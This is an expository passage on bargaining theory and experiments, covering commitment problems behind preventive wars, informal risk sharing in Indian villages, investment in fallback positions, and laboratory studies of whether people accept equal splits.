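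*Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on whether people accept a bad draw when nothing forces them to. The 198 participants played 30 rounds in fixed pairs. In each round, a pair competed for an indivisible prize of 100 laboratory francs, worth one cent each. If they fought, each player chose how much to spend, and their chance of winning equaled their share of the pair's total spending. In theory, self-interested, risk-neutral players each spend 25 francs, which leaves each with an expected gain of 25.

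A coin flip could award the prize without a fight, but only if both players accepted the result. A player who lost the flip would get nothing by accepting it and 25 on average by fighting, so the standard prediction is that losers always fight. This prediction applies to every round because everyone knew which round would be the last. The researchers compared three versions, and the percentages below are for rounds 5 to 29.

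| | Flip imposed, free | Flip optional, free | Flip optional, 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 44 | 62 | 92 |
| Pair saw the flip | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds without a fight | 54% | 41% | 20% |

Most losers accepted less than they could expect from fighting in that round. But a pair that always accepted the flip would average 50 each per round, or 45 if they had to pay for it, which is much more than 25. So a loser could have a selfish reason to accept if doing so kept the other player cooperative. The experiment had no single-round version, so it does not show how many losers would have accepted without that reason. Its participants were also more like foragers who insure each other than like parties with permanently unequal fallbacks, because the loser of one round could win the next. Since both players had the same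 prospects, the results do not favour equal gains over equal levels.

When the flip cost money, losers were more likely to accept the result. Kimbrough and colleagues think paying signalled a willingness to cooperate. They found little support for the idea that choosing a procedure makes it more legitimate, since losers were not significantly more likely to accept a free flip when it was optional than when it was imposed. The fee also discouraged so many pairs from using the flip that fights were most common when it cost money. Five of the pairs that never used the flip in these rounds still earned more than 90 francs per pair per round, the most a pair paying for it could earn. They spent very little on their fights, so they had found a peaceful way to share without the flip.

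### Larger societies

Binmore wants people to settle large social questions with the fairness norms they use in everyday life. Ślepowroński points out that Binmore repeatedly warns against generalising from small, close-knit groups to whole societies. Modern societies also coordinate through markets, hierarchies and legal systems, and Binmore does not show that fairness would work better than these. Ślepowroński proposes using fairness for local matters, such as how a community shares a common resource, and other methods for large ones. Central rules would protect basic rights and people's freedom to leave, so that local customs could not entrench oppression.

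Binmore had suggested that fairness might help with large problems where direct negotiation seems hopeless. His suggestion is a reason to try fairness there, but it doesn't provide the comparison Ślepowroński asks for.

Large societies have courts and governments to enforce agreements, and with an enforcer Binmore's own argument leads to a weighted total, not to equal gains. Binmore answers that police officers, judges and officials have their own interests, so they are players in the game rather than outside enforcers. But Seabright argues that courts and police work only because not everyone in them acts purely for personal gain. If he is right, many agreements between citizens have an enforcer reliable enough to weaken the case for equal gains.

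States have no common authority, so Binmore's argument, which assumes no enforcer, seems to fit them better. Yet Ślepowroński observes that states coordinate mainly through deterrence and the balance of power, and that these consistently override appeals to fairness.

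## Fallback positions that change before or after the agreement

A job offer, a new weapon or a bad harvest can change what a party would get without an agreement. Someone may then reject a division that everyone accepted at first. Parties who foresee this may refuse to sign, or may try to improve their fallbacks before they bargain.

### When a fallback rises after signing

In the main example, equal gains over fallbacks of 60 and 10 gives the parties 75 and 25. If the first party's fallback later rises to 80, it will leave unless it gets at least that much. Applying the rule again gives 85 and 15, but 80 and 20 would be enough to keep the first party in. If its fallback rises only to 70, it has no reason to leave, although applying the rule again would raise its payoff to 80. The participation condition therefore requires a new division only when someone would otherwise leave, and it doesn't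 require the new division to restore equal gains.

A penalty for leaving makes an agreement more durable. If each party has paid a deposit of 10 that it loses by leaving, the first party will stay at 75 until its fallback exceeds 85. But someone has to hold the deposits and pay them out as agreed, so the agreement again depends on a kind of enforcer.

### Promises made before power shifts

Suppose two states divide an income of 100 in each of two years. Either can start a war, which destroys a tenth of all the income still to come and gives the rest to the winner. One state is in decline and would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance next year.

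If the two states fight this year, the declining state expects 80% of 180, which is 144, and the rising state expects 36. Peace saves 20, so equal gains gives them 154 and 46. The declining state can get at most 100 of this in the first year, so the rising state has to promise it 54 in the second. But by then the rising state could expect 72 from a war, and it will leave its rival no more than 28. The declining state can therefore count on at most 128 from peace, so it does better by fighting now. No other division would prevent the war, because the declining state needs at least 144.

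Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses a model of this kind to explain preventive wars. The two states understand each other's motives perfectly, and both would prefer a peaceful division if someone could guarantee it. The declining state attacks because it expects to have to accept worse terms later, not because it expects to be attacked later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition for such breakdowns. Let $B$ be the value of everything the parties have to divide from now on, $M_i(t)$ what party $i$ can secure by force at time $t$, and $\delta$ the discount factor. If the first party is the rising one, bargaining fails when

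$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) \;>\; B - \big[M_1(t) + M_2(t)\big].$$

The left side is the shift in power and the right side is the surplus. In the example, without discounting, the shift is 72 − 36 = 36 and the surplus is 20. If war destroyed 30% of the income instead of 10%, the shift would be 28 and the surplus 60. Equal gains would then give the declining state 142, with 100 in the first year and 42 in the second. The rising state would keep 58 in the second year, slightly more than the 56 it could expect from fighting, so the agreement would last.

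Fearon's historical example is the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which would have allowed Russia to pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but a stronger Russia would clearly have had no reason to keep the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to a state that is about to develop superintelligent AI.

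One remedy is for the rising party to give up some of its future strength. Under the old diplomatic practice of "compensation," a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Fearon interprets this practice as such a remedy because it reduced the rivals' incentive to attack the state.

Concessions can also cause the shift in power. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, which have military value for whoever holds them. Powell also describes a model by Fearon in which each concession makes the recipient stronger and leads to a further demand. If power shifts gradually, the states never fight. Each demand leaves the weaker side indifferent between accepting and fighting, so the stronger side gets the whole surplus from peace rather than an equal share. War can follow if one concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly makes the recipient much stronger. Powell calculates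 that if fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, the recipient's chance of victory must jump by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this theory doesn't specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example above, fighting solves the problem only by assumption, because the winner takes everything and the loser can never challenge the result.

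### Sharing risk without commitment

Fallbacks can also rise and fall repeatedly. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1993) studies two people who would like to insure each other but cannot commit to future payments. In one example, rescaled here, a coin toss each year gives one of them 100 and the other nothing. Both value consuming an amount $c$ at $\sqrt{c}$ and count each year half as much as the year before.

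If the lucky person keeps everything and the two never share again, this year is worth 10 and all later years together are worth 5, for a total of 15. An equal split every year would be worth only 14.1, so the lucky person would leave. If whoever is lucky keeps 64 and gives away 36, staying is worth 8 this year and 7 for all later years together, which also totals 15 and is just enough for the lucky person to stay.

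A better fallback can end this arrangement. Suppose a charity gives 4 to anyone who is left with nothing. Leaving is then worth 16 to the lucky person, but no way of sharing the 100 is worth more than about 15.8 to them. The sharing ends, and each person's expected value per year falls from 7 to 6. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, mention a similar result by Attanasio and Ríos-Rull that compulsory public insurance can crowd out private insurance and may leave people worse off.

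Ligon and colleagues work out the best arrangement for households that can leave at any time. For each combination of incomes, there is a range of shares at which both households would stay. If last year's shares are within this year's range, they don't change. If they are outside it, they move to the nearest end of the range, where one household is only just willing to stay. (In general, the rule applies to the ratio of the households' marginal utilities, meaning the value each would get from a little more consumption. In the next example this comes to the same thing as consumption shares.)

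In the example, two households each earn 100 in a normal year, and each has a 10% chance every year of losing half of it. Their welfare is the logarithm of their consumption. With a discount factor of 0.95 and equal shares at the start, one possible sequence is:

| Year | Incomes | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| 2 | 50 and 100 | 73.5 and 76.5 |
| 3 | 100 and 100 | 98 and 102 |
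| 4 | 100 and 50 | 76.5 and 73.5 |
| 5 | 100 and 100 | 102 and 98 |

In year 2, the second household gives up 23.5 but insists on a 51% share, which it keeps until it suffers its own loss. The first household's payment of 2 in year 3 resembles a loan repayment, although the year-4 loss cancels whatever it still owes. Equal shares can last only if the discount factor is above about 0.965, and the households cannot share at all if it is below about 0.855. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, similarly finds that patient people share risk fully in the long run, while less patient people never do.

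### Which sharing rule this resembles

The next table applies several rules to the main example as the fallbacks change from year to year. It treats each fallback as the amount a party needs that year to stay, whereas the parties in the models above also consider later years.

| Fallbacks | Equal gains | Constrained equal levels | Least change from last year | Least change from first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
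| 60 and 10 | 75 and 25 | 60 and 40 | 75 and 25 | 75 and 25 |
| 80 and 10 | 85 and 15 | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 |
| 60 and 10 | 75 and 25 | 60 and 40 | 80 and 20 | 75 and 25 |
| 60 and 30 | 65 and 35 | 60 and 40 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |

The fourth column shows the risk-sharing rule that Ligon and colleagues derive. It resembles the constrained equal-levels rule more than equal gains because a fallback affects the division only when its holder would otherwise leave, as under the outside option principle. Unlike the constrained rule, it departs as little as possible from last year's division rather than from equality.

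The last column shows an earlier, simpler version by Coate and Ravallion, which returns to the original division whenever possible. If that division is equal, this version is the constrained equal-levels rule. It provides less insurance because a household cannot get more help today by accepting a smaller share in later years.

The theory doesn't determine the original division. Ligon and colleagues show that different starting shares lead to different efficient arrangements, so the parties could start from equal gains, equal levels or something else. If they aren't patient enough to share risk fully, the original division has no lasting effect, because once a household has needed a larger share to stay in the agreement, later shares depend only on what has happened since.

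### Evidence from three Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested the theory with six years of survey data from 34 households in Aurepalle, 36 in Shirapur and 36 in Kanzara, three villages in southern India. If households shared risk fully, a change in a household's share of village income would not affect its share of village consumption. If they shared no risk, the two shares would change by the same amount.

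Consumption shares changed by about 28% as much as income shares in Aurepalle, 12% as much in Shirapur and 13% as much in Kanzara. With parameters chosen to fit changes in consumption shares, the model predicts about 12.5%, 12.5% and 13%, respectively. It fits Shirapur and Kanzara well but predicts less than half of the response in Aurepalle.

The rules in the last two columns of the table fit the data almost equally well. With parameters chosen to fit consumption levels, the correlation between predicted and actual consumption is 0.73, 0.62 and 0.76 for the rule that starts from last year's shares, and 0.73, 0.59 and 0.75 for the one that returns to the original shares. Both do better than full risk-sharing, for which the correlations are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.69. Ligon and colleagues did not test a rule that recalculates equal gains each year.

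When the model fits the changes in consumption well, it predicts too much inequality, because richer households consumed less than it implies. This could mean that the villagers cared about final levels, but Ligon and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that the model leaves out saving. That could matter a great deal in Aurepalle, where total income was 1.6 to 2.9 times total consumption.

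The model also assumes that households leave one at a time. In *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing*, Bold lets groups leave and continue to share risk among themselves. What a household needs to stay then depends partly on the current incomes of others who might leave.

### Investing in a better fallback

Parties who expect to bargain can improve their fallbacks beforehand. With two parties and a fixed total, a party that raises its fallback by one unit gets half a unit more under equal gains, the same as it would get by exaggerating its fallback by one unit, as discussed earlier. Under the constrained equal-levels rule, it gets nothing more while its fallback is below half the total, and a full unit more above that.

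Suppose two parties can produce 100 together, each has a fallback of 10, and each can raise its fallback to 40 at a cost of 12. Under equal gains, raising its fallback adds 15 to a party's share whether or not the other party does the same, so both pay. Their fallbacks are then equal again, so each gets 50, as it would have without paying, and has wasted 12. Under the constrained rule, a party gains nothing by raising its fallback to 40, so neither pays.

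The comparison can go the other way for a party that is already well placed. If the first party in the main example could raise its fallback from 60 to 80 at a cost of 14, it would earn an extra 10 under equal gains and an extra 20 under the constrained rule, so only the second would justify the investment.

In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) study this problem with two parties that claim the same land. Each first divides its resources between guns and productive labour. The guns determine each party's chance of winning if they fight. Both prefer a guaranteed share of the land to a gamble on all of it, because each extra piece is worth less to them than the one before. They then divide the land by a rule they have accepted in advance.

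The model includes a third rule, equal sacrifice, alongside equal gains and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Under equal sacrifice, each party gives up the same amount relative to the most it could get without driving the other below its fallback. Identical parties buy the most guns under equal gains and the fewest under equal sacrifice. They split the land in half under all three rules, so the guns give neither an advantage, and both are worst off under equal gains.

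Under equal gains, a gun directly raises its owner's fallback, while its cost reduces the surplus that both parties share. Under equal sacrifice, a gun helps its owner only by lowering the most that the other party could get, and it also lowers the most its owner could get. When Anbarci and colleagues simulated unequal parties, equal sacrifice stayed best for both unless the differences were large. With large differences, sometimes no rule was best for both, but equal gains never was.

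These results depend on the declining value of land. If the parties can transfer welfare one for one, equal sacrifice and equal gains are the same rule. In the main example, the first party could get at most 90 and the second at most 40, so if each sacrifices 15, they get 75 and 25, as they would under equal gains. When only money is at stake, replacing equal gains with equal sacrifice would therefore not reduce arming. To reduce it, the parties would need a rule that gives less weight to fallbacks, such as the constrained rule when both fallbacks are below half the total.

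*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison to parties that can also trade with each other. If the gains from trade are large, equal sacrifice and equal gains can each support peace without arming, while Nash's solution always leads to some arming. So equal gains does not always encourage the most arming.

The cost of maintaining a fallback can also make peace unattractive. Suppose two equally strong states split an income of 100 a year evenly, but each must spend 15 of its share on weapons to deter the other. Peace leaves each with 35. If a war would destroy a fifth of the income and make further spending unnecessary, each would expect 40 a year from fighting. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war because it doesn't require a shift in power.

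These models assume that parties care how strong the other side's fallback is but not how it became strong. The title of Morita and Servátka's (2018) experimental paper describes investment in an outside option as opportunistic behaviour. If people resent such an investment enough to offer the investor worse terms, the investment earns less than the formulas suggest.

### Denying threats a reward

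Diplomats often condemn threats while their governments continue to arm. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that this may be more than hypocrisy, because such statements help maintain a norm against letting threats affect the terms of an agreement. Governments that expect threats to have little effect have less reason to spend money on them.

One way to apply such a norm is to fix the baseline at a date before anyone could manipulate it. In the earlier example, the threat of sabotage raised the second party's payoff under equal gains from 25 to 45. If the baseline were fixed at 60 and 10, that payoff would stay at 25 despite the threat.

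But if the second party has really committed itself to the sabotage, the first gets 55 by giving in and 15 by refusing, so refusing to reward the threat would leave it 40 worse off. The norm works only if the second party expects a refusal and therefore never makes the commitment.

A fixed baseline also fails when a fallback has risen permanently, because any rule that satisfies the participation condition must give a party at least its current fallback, however the party obtained it. If the first party can raise its fallback to 90 while the second stays at 10, every such rule gives them 90 and 10. If the first party starts at 60, the increase is worth 15 to it under equal gains and 30 under the constrained rule, because equal gains already gave it more. If it starts at 10, the increase is worth 40 under both. A rule that satisfies the condition can therefore remove the reward for small increases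 in a fallback, but not for large ones.

It can also be hard to tell a threat from a legitimate improvement. A country may need an army to defend itself against a third country, and a worker may learn a skill that other employers value. To reward legitimate improvements but not threats, the parties would have to agree on the purpose of each investment.

Finally, Anbarci and colleagues assume that both parties, once armed, follow the rule they expected when they decided how much to arm. But without an enforcer, a party that has armed more heavily than the other can insist on a rule that gives more weight to fallbacks, because it would do better under that rule.

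## What people accept in bargaining experiments

Experimenters can test whether people refuse agreements that pay them less than their fallback by giving one person in a pair a fallback worth more than half of what the two can earn together. That person then loses money by accepting an equal split. In some experiments, people in this position almost always refused equal splits, but in others most accepted them.

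People also turn down some agreements that would make them better off, so even equal gains may not win their consent.

### Equal splits at a loss

In 1982 the economist Elizabeth Hoffman and the legal scholar Matthew Spitzer published an experiment in which two people jointly chose one of seven numbers, each of which paid them different amounts. *Behind the Screens* (Backstrom, Eckel and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one of the payoff tables. One number paid the first person 4 dollars and the second 10, and the other six paid at most 12 in total. At the extremes, one number paid the first person 11 and the second nothing, and another paid the first nothing and the second 12.

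A coin flip decided which of the two people would be the controller, who could choose a number without the other's consent. The other person could offer the controller part of their own earnings in return for a different choice. If they reached a deal, both signed a written agreement.

If the first person wins the flip, the fallbacks are 11 dollars and 0, and the surplus is 3 dollars. Dividing the surplus equally, as equal gains requires, gives the controller 12.50 and the other person 1.50. An equal split of the full 14 dollars gives each person 7, which is 4 less than the controller's fallback. If the second person wins, an equal split leaves the controller 5 dollars below the fallback.

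Pairs chose the number with the largest total 95% of the time. A third of the pairs that bargained only once divided the money equally, so their controllers took a loss even though they would not bargain with that partner again. In repeated bargaining, 90% of divisions were equal. A controller who expected to meet the same person again may have had a selfish reason to share, like the losers who accepted a coin flip in the experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues.

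Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) warn in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* that these results may not carry over to anonymous bargaining, because the participants met in person and had to sign a record of their agreement together.

*Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness* (Hoffman and Spitzer, 1985) examined another explanation, that controllers shared because winning a coin flip didn't make them feel entitled to the money. In some sessions, the two players competed for control in a game. In some, controllers were told in the instructions that they had earned the role. The table shows how many bargains ended in an equal division.

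| Control decided by | Neutral instructions | Instructions that called the role earned |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 10 of 22 | 9 of 20 |
| Game | 9 of 22 | 4 of 22 |

Choosing the controller by a game instead of a coin flip had little effect by itself, as did telling controllers they had earned the role, but together the two changes reduced equal divisions by more than half. Controllers who had won the game and read that they had earned the role took an average of $4.52 more than half of the total, compared with $1.00 more after a coin flip and neutral instructions. But Anbarci and Feltovich point out that even the controllers with an earned role received less on average than they could have taken alone.

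Instructions telling controllers that they had earned their advantage may have led them to think the experimenter wouldn't disapprove if they used it. If so, some controllers in the neutral version shared because they thought they were supposed to, and their sharing is weak evidence of what they would do in a negotiation of their own.

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) found a similar pattern in games where one person proposes or dictates a division. First movers acted significantly more in their own interest if they had earned the position by scoring high on a general knowledge quiz and the instructions described the position as earned.

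### Face to face and by chat

Backstrom and colleagues repeated Hoffman and Spitzer's design with 192 students at Texas A&M University. Half bargained face to face and half through a chat program. Each student bargained ten times, for 960 bargains in all. Some met a new partner every time, and others kept each partner for two rounds. Control went either to someone chosen at random or to the winner of a contest. In the second case, the instructions also said that the winner had earned control.

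The table shows how many of the 120 bargains in each version ended within a dollar of an equal split and how often controllers ignored their partner and took the most they could get alone.

| Control decided by | Rounds with each partner | Near-equal splits, face to face | Near-equal splits, chat | Took maximum alone, face to face | Took maximum alone, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 | 103 | 36 | 2% | 43% |
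| Chance | 2 | 97 | 88 | 9% | 13% |
| Contest | 1 | 54 | 5 | 7% | 68% |
| Contest | 2 | 70 | 12 | 19% | 59% |

Overall, 68% of face-to-face bargains ended in near-equal splits, compared with 29% of bargains by chat. Controllers who had earned the role and met each partner only once, by chat, almost never agreed to equal levels. Under similar conditions face to face, controllers agreed to a near-equal split in 54 of 120 bargains. So whether people refuse a loss depends heavily on whether they bargain face to face.

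Chat made little difference when chance decided who had control and partners met twice. Either player could lack control in the next round, so sharing in both rounds protected them both. The winner of a contest had more reason to expect to win again, which may be why chat reduced near-equal splits so much more in the last row.

Backstrom and colleagues conclude that the sharing they saw face to face came largely from a wish to avoid conflict and embarrassment. They argue that moving to chat would not have changed the outcomes so drastically if controllers had cared about their partners' payoffs. This doesn't quite follow, because people may care more about someone they can see. Backstrom and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Charness and Gneezy in which people gave more money to a stranger after learning the stranger's family name, even though learning a name doesn't expose the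 giver to conflict or embarrassment.

The reason a party accepts less than its fallback matters for the participation argument. A party that gives way only to avoid an awkward meeting can send a letter or a lawyer next time, while one that cares about the other side's welfare may keep accepting less.

Pairs reached the largest total in 90% of face-to-face bargains but only 67% of those by chat. In the first round of chat, the party without control asked the controller to give up, on average, 62% of what the controller could have taken alone. An equal split in the payoff table above would have meant giving up only about 36% or 42%. Controllers refused many of these requests, and the pair then lost the surplus. By the tenth round the average request had fallen to 24%, and about 80% of pairs reached the largest total in the later rounds.

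As the argument from voluntary participation predicts, one side asked for too much, the other walked away, and both could have done better. But the weaker parties learned to ask for less, which did not require asking for equal gains in particular.

However, Backstrom and colleagues mention a 1999 study by Croson in which agreements made by computer were significantly more equal than those made in person. Croson's participants bargained over problems in which both sides could win, whereas a controller always loses by agreeing to an equal split.

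Some of the original findings also did not replicate. In the first two face-to-face rounds, which match the original experiments most closely, about three quarters of bargains ended in near-equal splits whether partners met once or twice, so the large effect of repetition found in 1982 was absent. When the controlling role was earned, half of bargains ended this way, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance in so few bargains. The effect of earning the role is clearer over all ten rounds, in which 200 of 240 bargains ended in near-equal splits when chance decided control and 124 of 240 when a contest did.

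### How closely agreements follow fallbacks

Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers always had a fallback far above half of the total. To find out what happens when fallbacks vary, Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen divide £10 in pairs. Before bargaining, each participant spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers using a key, and each correct string added 15 pence to their fallback. Without telling the participants, the experimenters gave one member of each pair shorter strings, so the fallbacks were usually unequal but appeared to depend on effort. In 105 of the 440 bargains, one person's fallback was above £5.

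Half of the participants made simultaneous demands. Each named one amount without seeing the other's, and both received their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than £10. The other half exchanged proposals on a screen for up to two minutes, but could not send messages.

Under equal gains, raising one person's fallback by a pound raises that person's payoff by 50 pence and lowers the other person's by 50 pence. The response in the table is the observed gain plus the observed loss, as a percentage of the predicted total, for pairs that reached agreement.

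| | Simultaneous demands | Free-form proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bargains that ended in agreement | 62% | 80% |
| Equal splits, if neither fallback was above half | 54% | 42% |
| Equal splits, if one fallback was above half | 5% | 8% |
| Response, if neither fallback was above half | 25% | 68% |
| Response, if one fallback was above half | 72% | 87% |

Equal splits were common when they cost nobody money but nearly disappeared when they cost someone money. This is stronger evidence for the second premise than Hoffman and Spitzer's results are against it, at least for bargaining between strangers who never meet.

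When neither fallback was above half, people used their bargaining position less than theory predicts. Someone with a fallback of £4 whose partner had £1 could have held out for £6.50 under equal gains, but many such people settled for £5. In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, Anbarci and Feltovich drew fallbacks at random between 5% and 45% of the total. People responded to their fallbacks about 40% as strongly as predicted with simultaneous demands and about 60% as strongly with free-form proposals. Other experiments that they review also mostly found between half and nine tenths of the predicted response. The only response they could not distinguish statistically from the full prediction was in free-form bargaining with one fallback above half, where they estimated it at 87% of the prediction.

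Anbarci and Feltovich attribute the weak response more to the difficulty of coordinating than to a dislike of inequality. They doubt that a dislike of inequality is enough to explain it, because people should dislike an unequal result as much after exchanging proposals as after making simultaneous demands. When two people must each name a number without talking, half is the easiest number to expect from the other. Proposals make it easier to settle on something else, and a fallback above £5 removes half as an obvious choice.

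They also suspect that if participants had received their fallbacks first and then bargained over the remainder, most pairs would instead have split the remainder equally, which is equal gains. If so, the choice between the rules depends partly on whether the parties see themselves as dividing everything they will have or only what they add by cooperating. The two firms discussed earlier would then be more likely to choose equal gains for a joint project than for a merger, even if the payoffs were identical.

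A full response doesn't establish that people follow the equal-gains rule, however, because the constrained equal-levels rule also predicts a response of 100% once one fallback is above half the total. An extra pound of that fallback then raises the holder's payoff by a pound and lowers the other person's by a pound. Averaged over the two people, an extra pound on one's own fallback adds 50 pence to one's payoff and an extra pound on the other person's takes away 50 pence, just as under equal gains. With fallbacks of £6 and £1, equal gains leads to payoffs of £7.50 and £2.50, while constrained equal levels leads to £6 and £4. The two rules can be told apart by whether the better-placed person gets more than their fallback.

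The constrained rule makes a different prediction when neither fallback is above half, because it then always gives an equal split and the response should be zero. The 68% response in free-form bargaining was closer to equal gains, while the 25% response with simultaneous demands was closer to the constrained rule.

Binmore and colleagues' experiment on outside options was more favourable to the constrained rule. The outside option principle, which gives the same division as that rule, performed well compared with the conventional prediction of equal gains.

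The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Anbarci and Feltovich's participants could end the talks themselves, but they also received their fallbacks if time ran out or their demands clashed. In the models described earlier, such a risk of accidental failure restores equal gains. People still responded less than those models predict, so the difference in procedure is at most part of the explanation.

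### Refusing a gain

People may refuse a rule that leaves everyone better off. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) in which one person chose between two possible demands and the other could reject the choice, leaving both with nothing. People rejected a demand for 80% of the money much more often when the proposer could have asked for half than when the only alternative was a demand for all of it. Accepting would have given them 20% instead of nothing in both cases, but the proposer had passed up a fairer offer only in the first.

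Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025), in *When Norms are Abandoned*, studied refusals of this kind when both parties had already chosen the same rule. They asked 114 students in Japan to choose between equal levels, equal gains and proportional division, which gives each party a share of the total in proportion to its fallback. With fallbacks of 400 and 100 yen and a total of 2,000, for example, the rules give:

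| Rule | Party with 400 | Party with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal levels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal gains | 1,150 | 850 |
| Proportional division | 1,600 | 400 |

The students made this choice before they knew their fallbacks. Equal gains received 40% of the choices, proportional division 35% and equal levels 25%. If both partners chose the same rule, a student with an even chance of being the better-placed or the worse-placed party would expect half of the total under any of the three. Only equal levels removes the risk of getting less than half, but it was the least popular. Perhaps many students expected to do well in the task that followed, or thought people who did well should get more.

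In that task, students moved sliders on a screen to the middle of a scale. In each of eight rounds, they met a new partner, and the one with the better score received a fallback of 400, 500 or 600 yen, while the other received 100, 200 or 300. They had between 1,000 and 2,000 yen to divide. If the two had chosen different rules, they bargained. If they had chosen the same rule, either could still abandon it and bargain. The next table shows how often people with each fallback abandoned a shared rule.

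| Shared rule | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal levels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 36% | 67% | 15% |
| Equal gains | 33% | 17% | 22% | 28% | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Proportional division | 90% | 66% | 35% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Only better-placed parties abandoned equal levels, but few of them can have faced a loss, which is the participation argument's reason for refusing. The smallest total was 1,000 yen, so equal levels always gave each party at least 500. Only someone with a fallback of 600 and a total below 1,200 could end up worse off. The percentages in the table correspond to about ten refusals, one at a fallback of 400, five at 500 and four at 600, so at most four can have been refusals of a loss.

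The others refused a division that left them at least as well off as their fallback, and usually better off. Suppose the fallbacks are 500 and 200 and the total is 1,200. An equal-levels division gives each party 600, a gain of 100 for the first and 400 for the second. An equal-gains division would give the first party 750. A first party who objects to 600 must be comparing the offer with something other than the fallback, such as the other party's gain or what they think they could win by bargaining.

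The same is true of proportional division. It always gave the worse-placed party more than its fallback, because the total was always larger than the sum of the fallbacks. In the example above, it would have quadrupled the money of the party with a fallback of 100, yet 90% of those with that fallback abandoned it. Pairs went on to bargain in 43 cases after both had chosen this rule, and the worse-placed party started the bargaining in 42 of them.

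These results give some support to equal gains, though for a different reason from the participation argument. Similar numbers of worse-placed and better-placed parties abandoned equal gains (21 and 23), whereas the objections to each of the other two rules came almost entirely from one side. But overall, people abandoned equal gains more often than equal levels, even though nobody can lose under equal gains. Equal levels kept the most followers despite sometimes imposing a loss.

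Self-selection may explain part of that difference, because the students who chose equal levels were a minority and may have been unusually attached to equality. Students who preferred proportional division but accepted equal levels would be better evidence of which rules people in general will accept.

People also lost little by abandoning a rule when they could negotiate freely. They did so 35% of the time if they could exchange messages and proposals, 25% if they could exchange messages before making simultaneous demands, and 20% if they had to make those demands without communicating. Free negotiation wasted only about 5% of the total on average, compared with 23% when there was no communication. So some people who refused were trying to get a better deal and would have accepted the original division if refusing had been riskier.

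Pham and colleagues also stress that the final results were most often closest to equal gains. This was true of 52% of payoffs agreed in free negotiation and 46% of simultaneous demands, which they compare with the one third expected if each rule were equally likely. That benchmark is too low. In their design, equal gains always lies between equal levels and proportional division, so it is the closest rule for exactly half of the range between them. In the example, that range runs from 1,000 to 1,600 for the better-placed party, and payoffs between 1,075 and 1,375 are closest to equal gains. If agreements had been spread evenly over the range, about 50% would have been closest to equal gains.

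Pham and colleagues suggest that equal gains may have appealed to people as a compromise. The students' messages provide some separate evidence for equal gains, since several argued that it was the fairest of the three rules. Others proposed splitting the money in half, and some of them cited their equal scores in the slider task as a reason to ignore the unequal fallbacks.

### From students to firms and states

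A controller who accepted an equal split in Hoffman and Spitzer's experiment gave up 4 or 5 dollars, more than a third of the fallback. A student can easily afford to lose that much to avoid an unpleasant conversation, but a firm is much less likely to give up a third of its income for that reason.

Larger stakes should also make people less willing to refuse a gain. Pham and colleagues found no clear effect of the total between 1,000 and 2,000 yen, but they expect that people would abandon a shared rule less often if much more money were at risk. Their students received about 2,430 yen on average, worth about 21 dollars in purchasing power. If they are right, high stakes bring behaviour closer to the argument's assumptions, since people would accept fewer losses and turn down fewer gains. None of these experiments tested this with large sums.

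Personal contact is harder to classify. Diplomats and executives often meet in person and deal with each other for years, so they resemble the students who shared most readily. But they usually negotiate for others. A board or parliament that has to approve the agreement may never meet the other side, and it can judge the terms as coldly as the controllers did by chat. A negotiator who gives too much away to avoid embarrassment may have to explain this at home. The results from anonymous bargaining are probably the better guide to agreements that need such approval.

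Ownership supports the same conclusion. Participants in an experiment know that the money came from the experimenter, even if they worked for it. A firm already has the customers, staff and equipment that make up its fallback, and will probably feel more entitled to them than a student does to a few pounds from a typing task. The direct evidence for this effect is modest, though. Anbarci and Feltovich cite a later experiment by Feltovich in which people made slightly but significantly more use of a fallback that they had earned than of one assigned at random.

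Students in these experiments also knew exactly what both sides would get without an agreement. Firms and states often have to guess, and that uncertainty can cause talks to fail. Even with full information, a fifth of Anbarci and Feltovich's free-form bargains failed, although every pair had something to gain.

The sizes of the effects are unlikely to carry over to other settings. They varied even among students who took part in nearly the same experiment, as the missing effect of repetition shows. They may also depend on who takes part. In Pham and colleagues' sample, 43% of men but only 24% of women chose proportional division, and women most often chose equal gains. A comparison between types of bargaining within one experiment is more reliable than a figure such as 87%, but applying it to states or firms requires some idea of which type their negotiations resemble.

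Pham and colleagues try to make the connection through historical cases. The United Nations plan of 1947 proposed a roughly equal division of land in Palestine, and the Palestinian leadership rejected it as unfair to the larger Arab population. Pham and colleagues liken this to a better-placed party's refusal of equal levels. But having a larger population is a reason to claim more land, which is different from having a better fallback. To support the comparison, they would need to estimate what each side expected to get if the plan failed.

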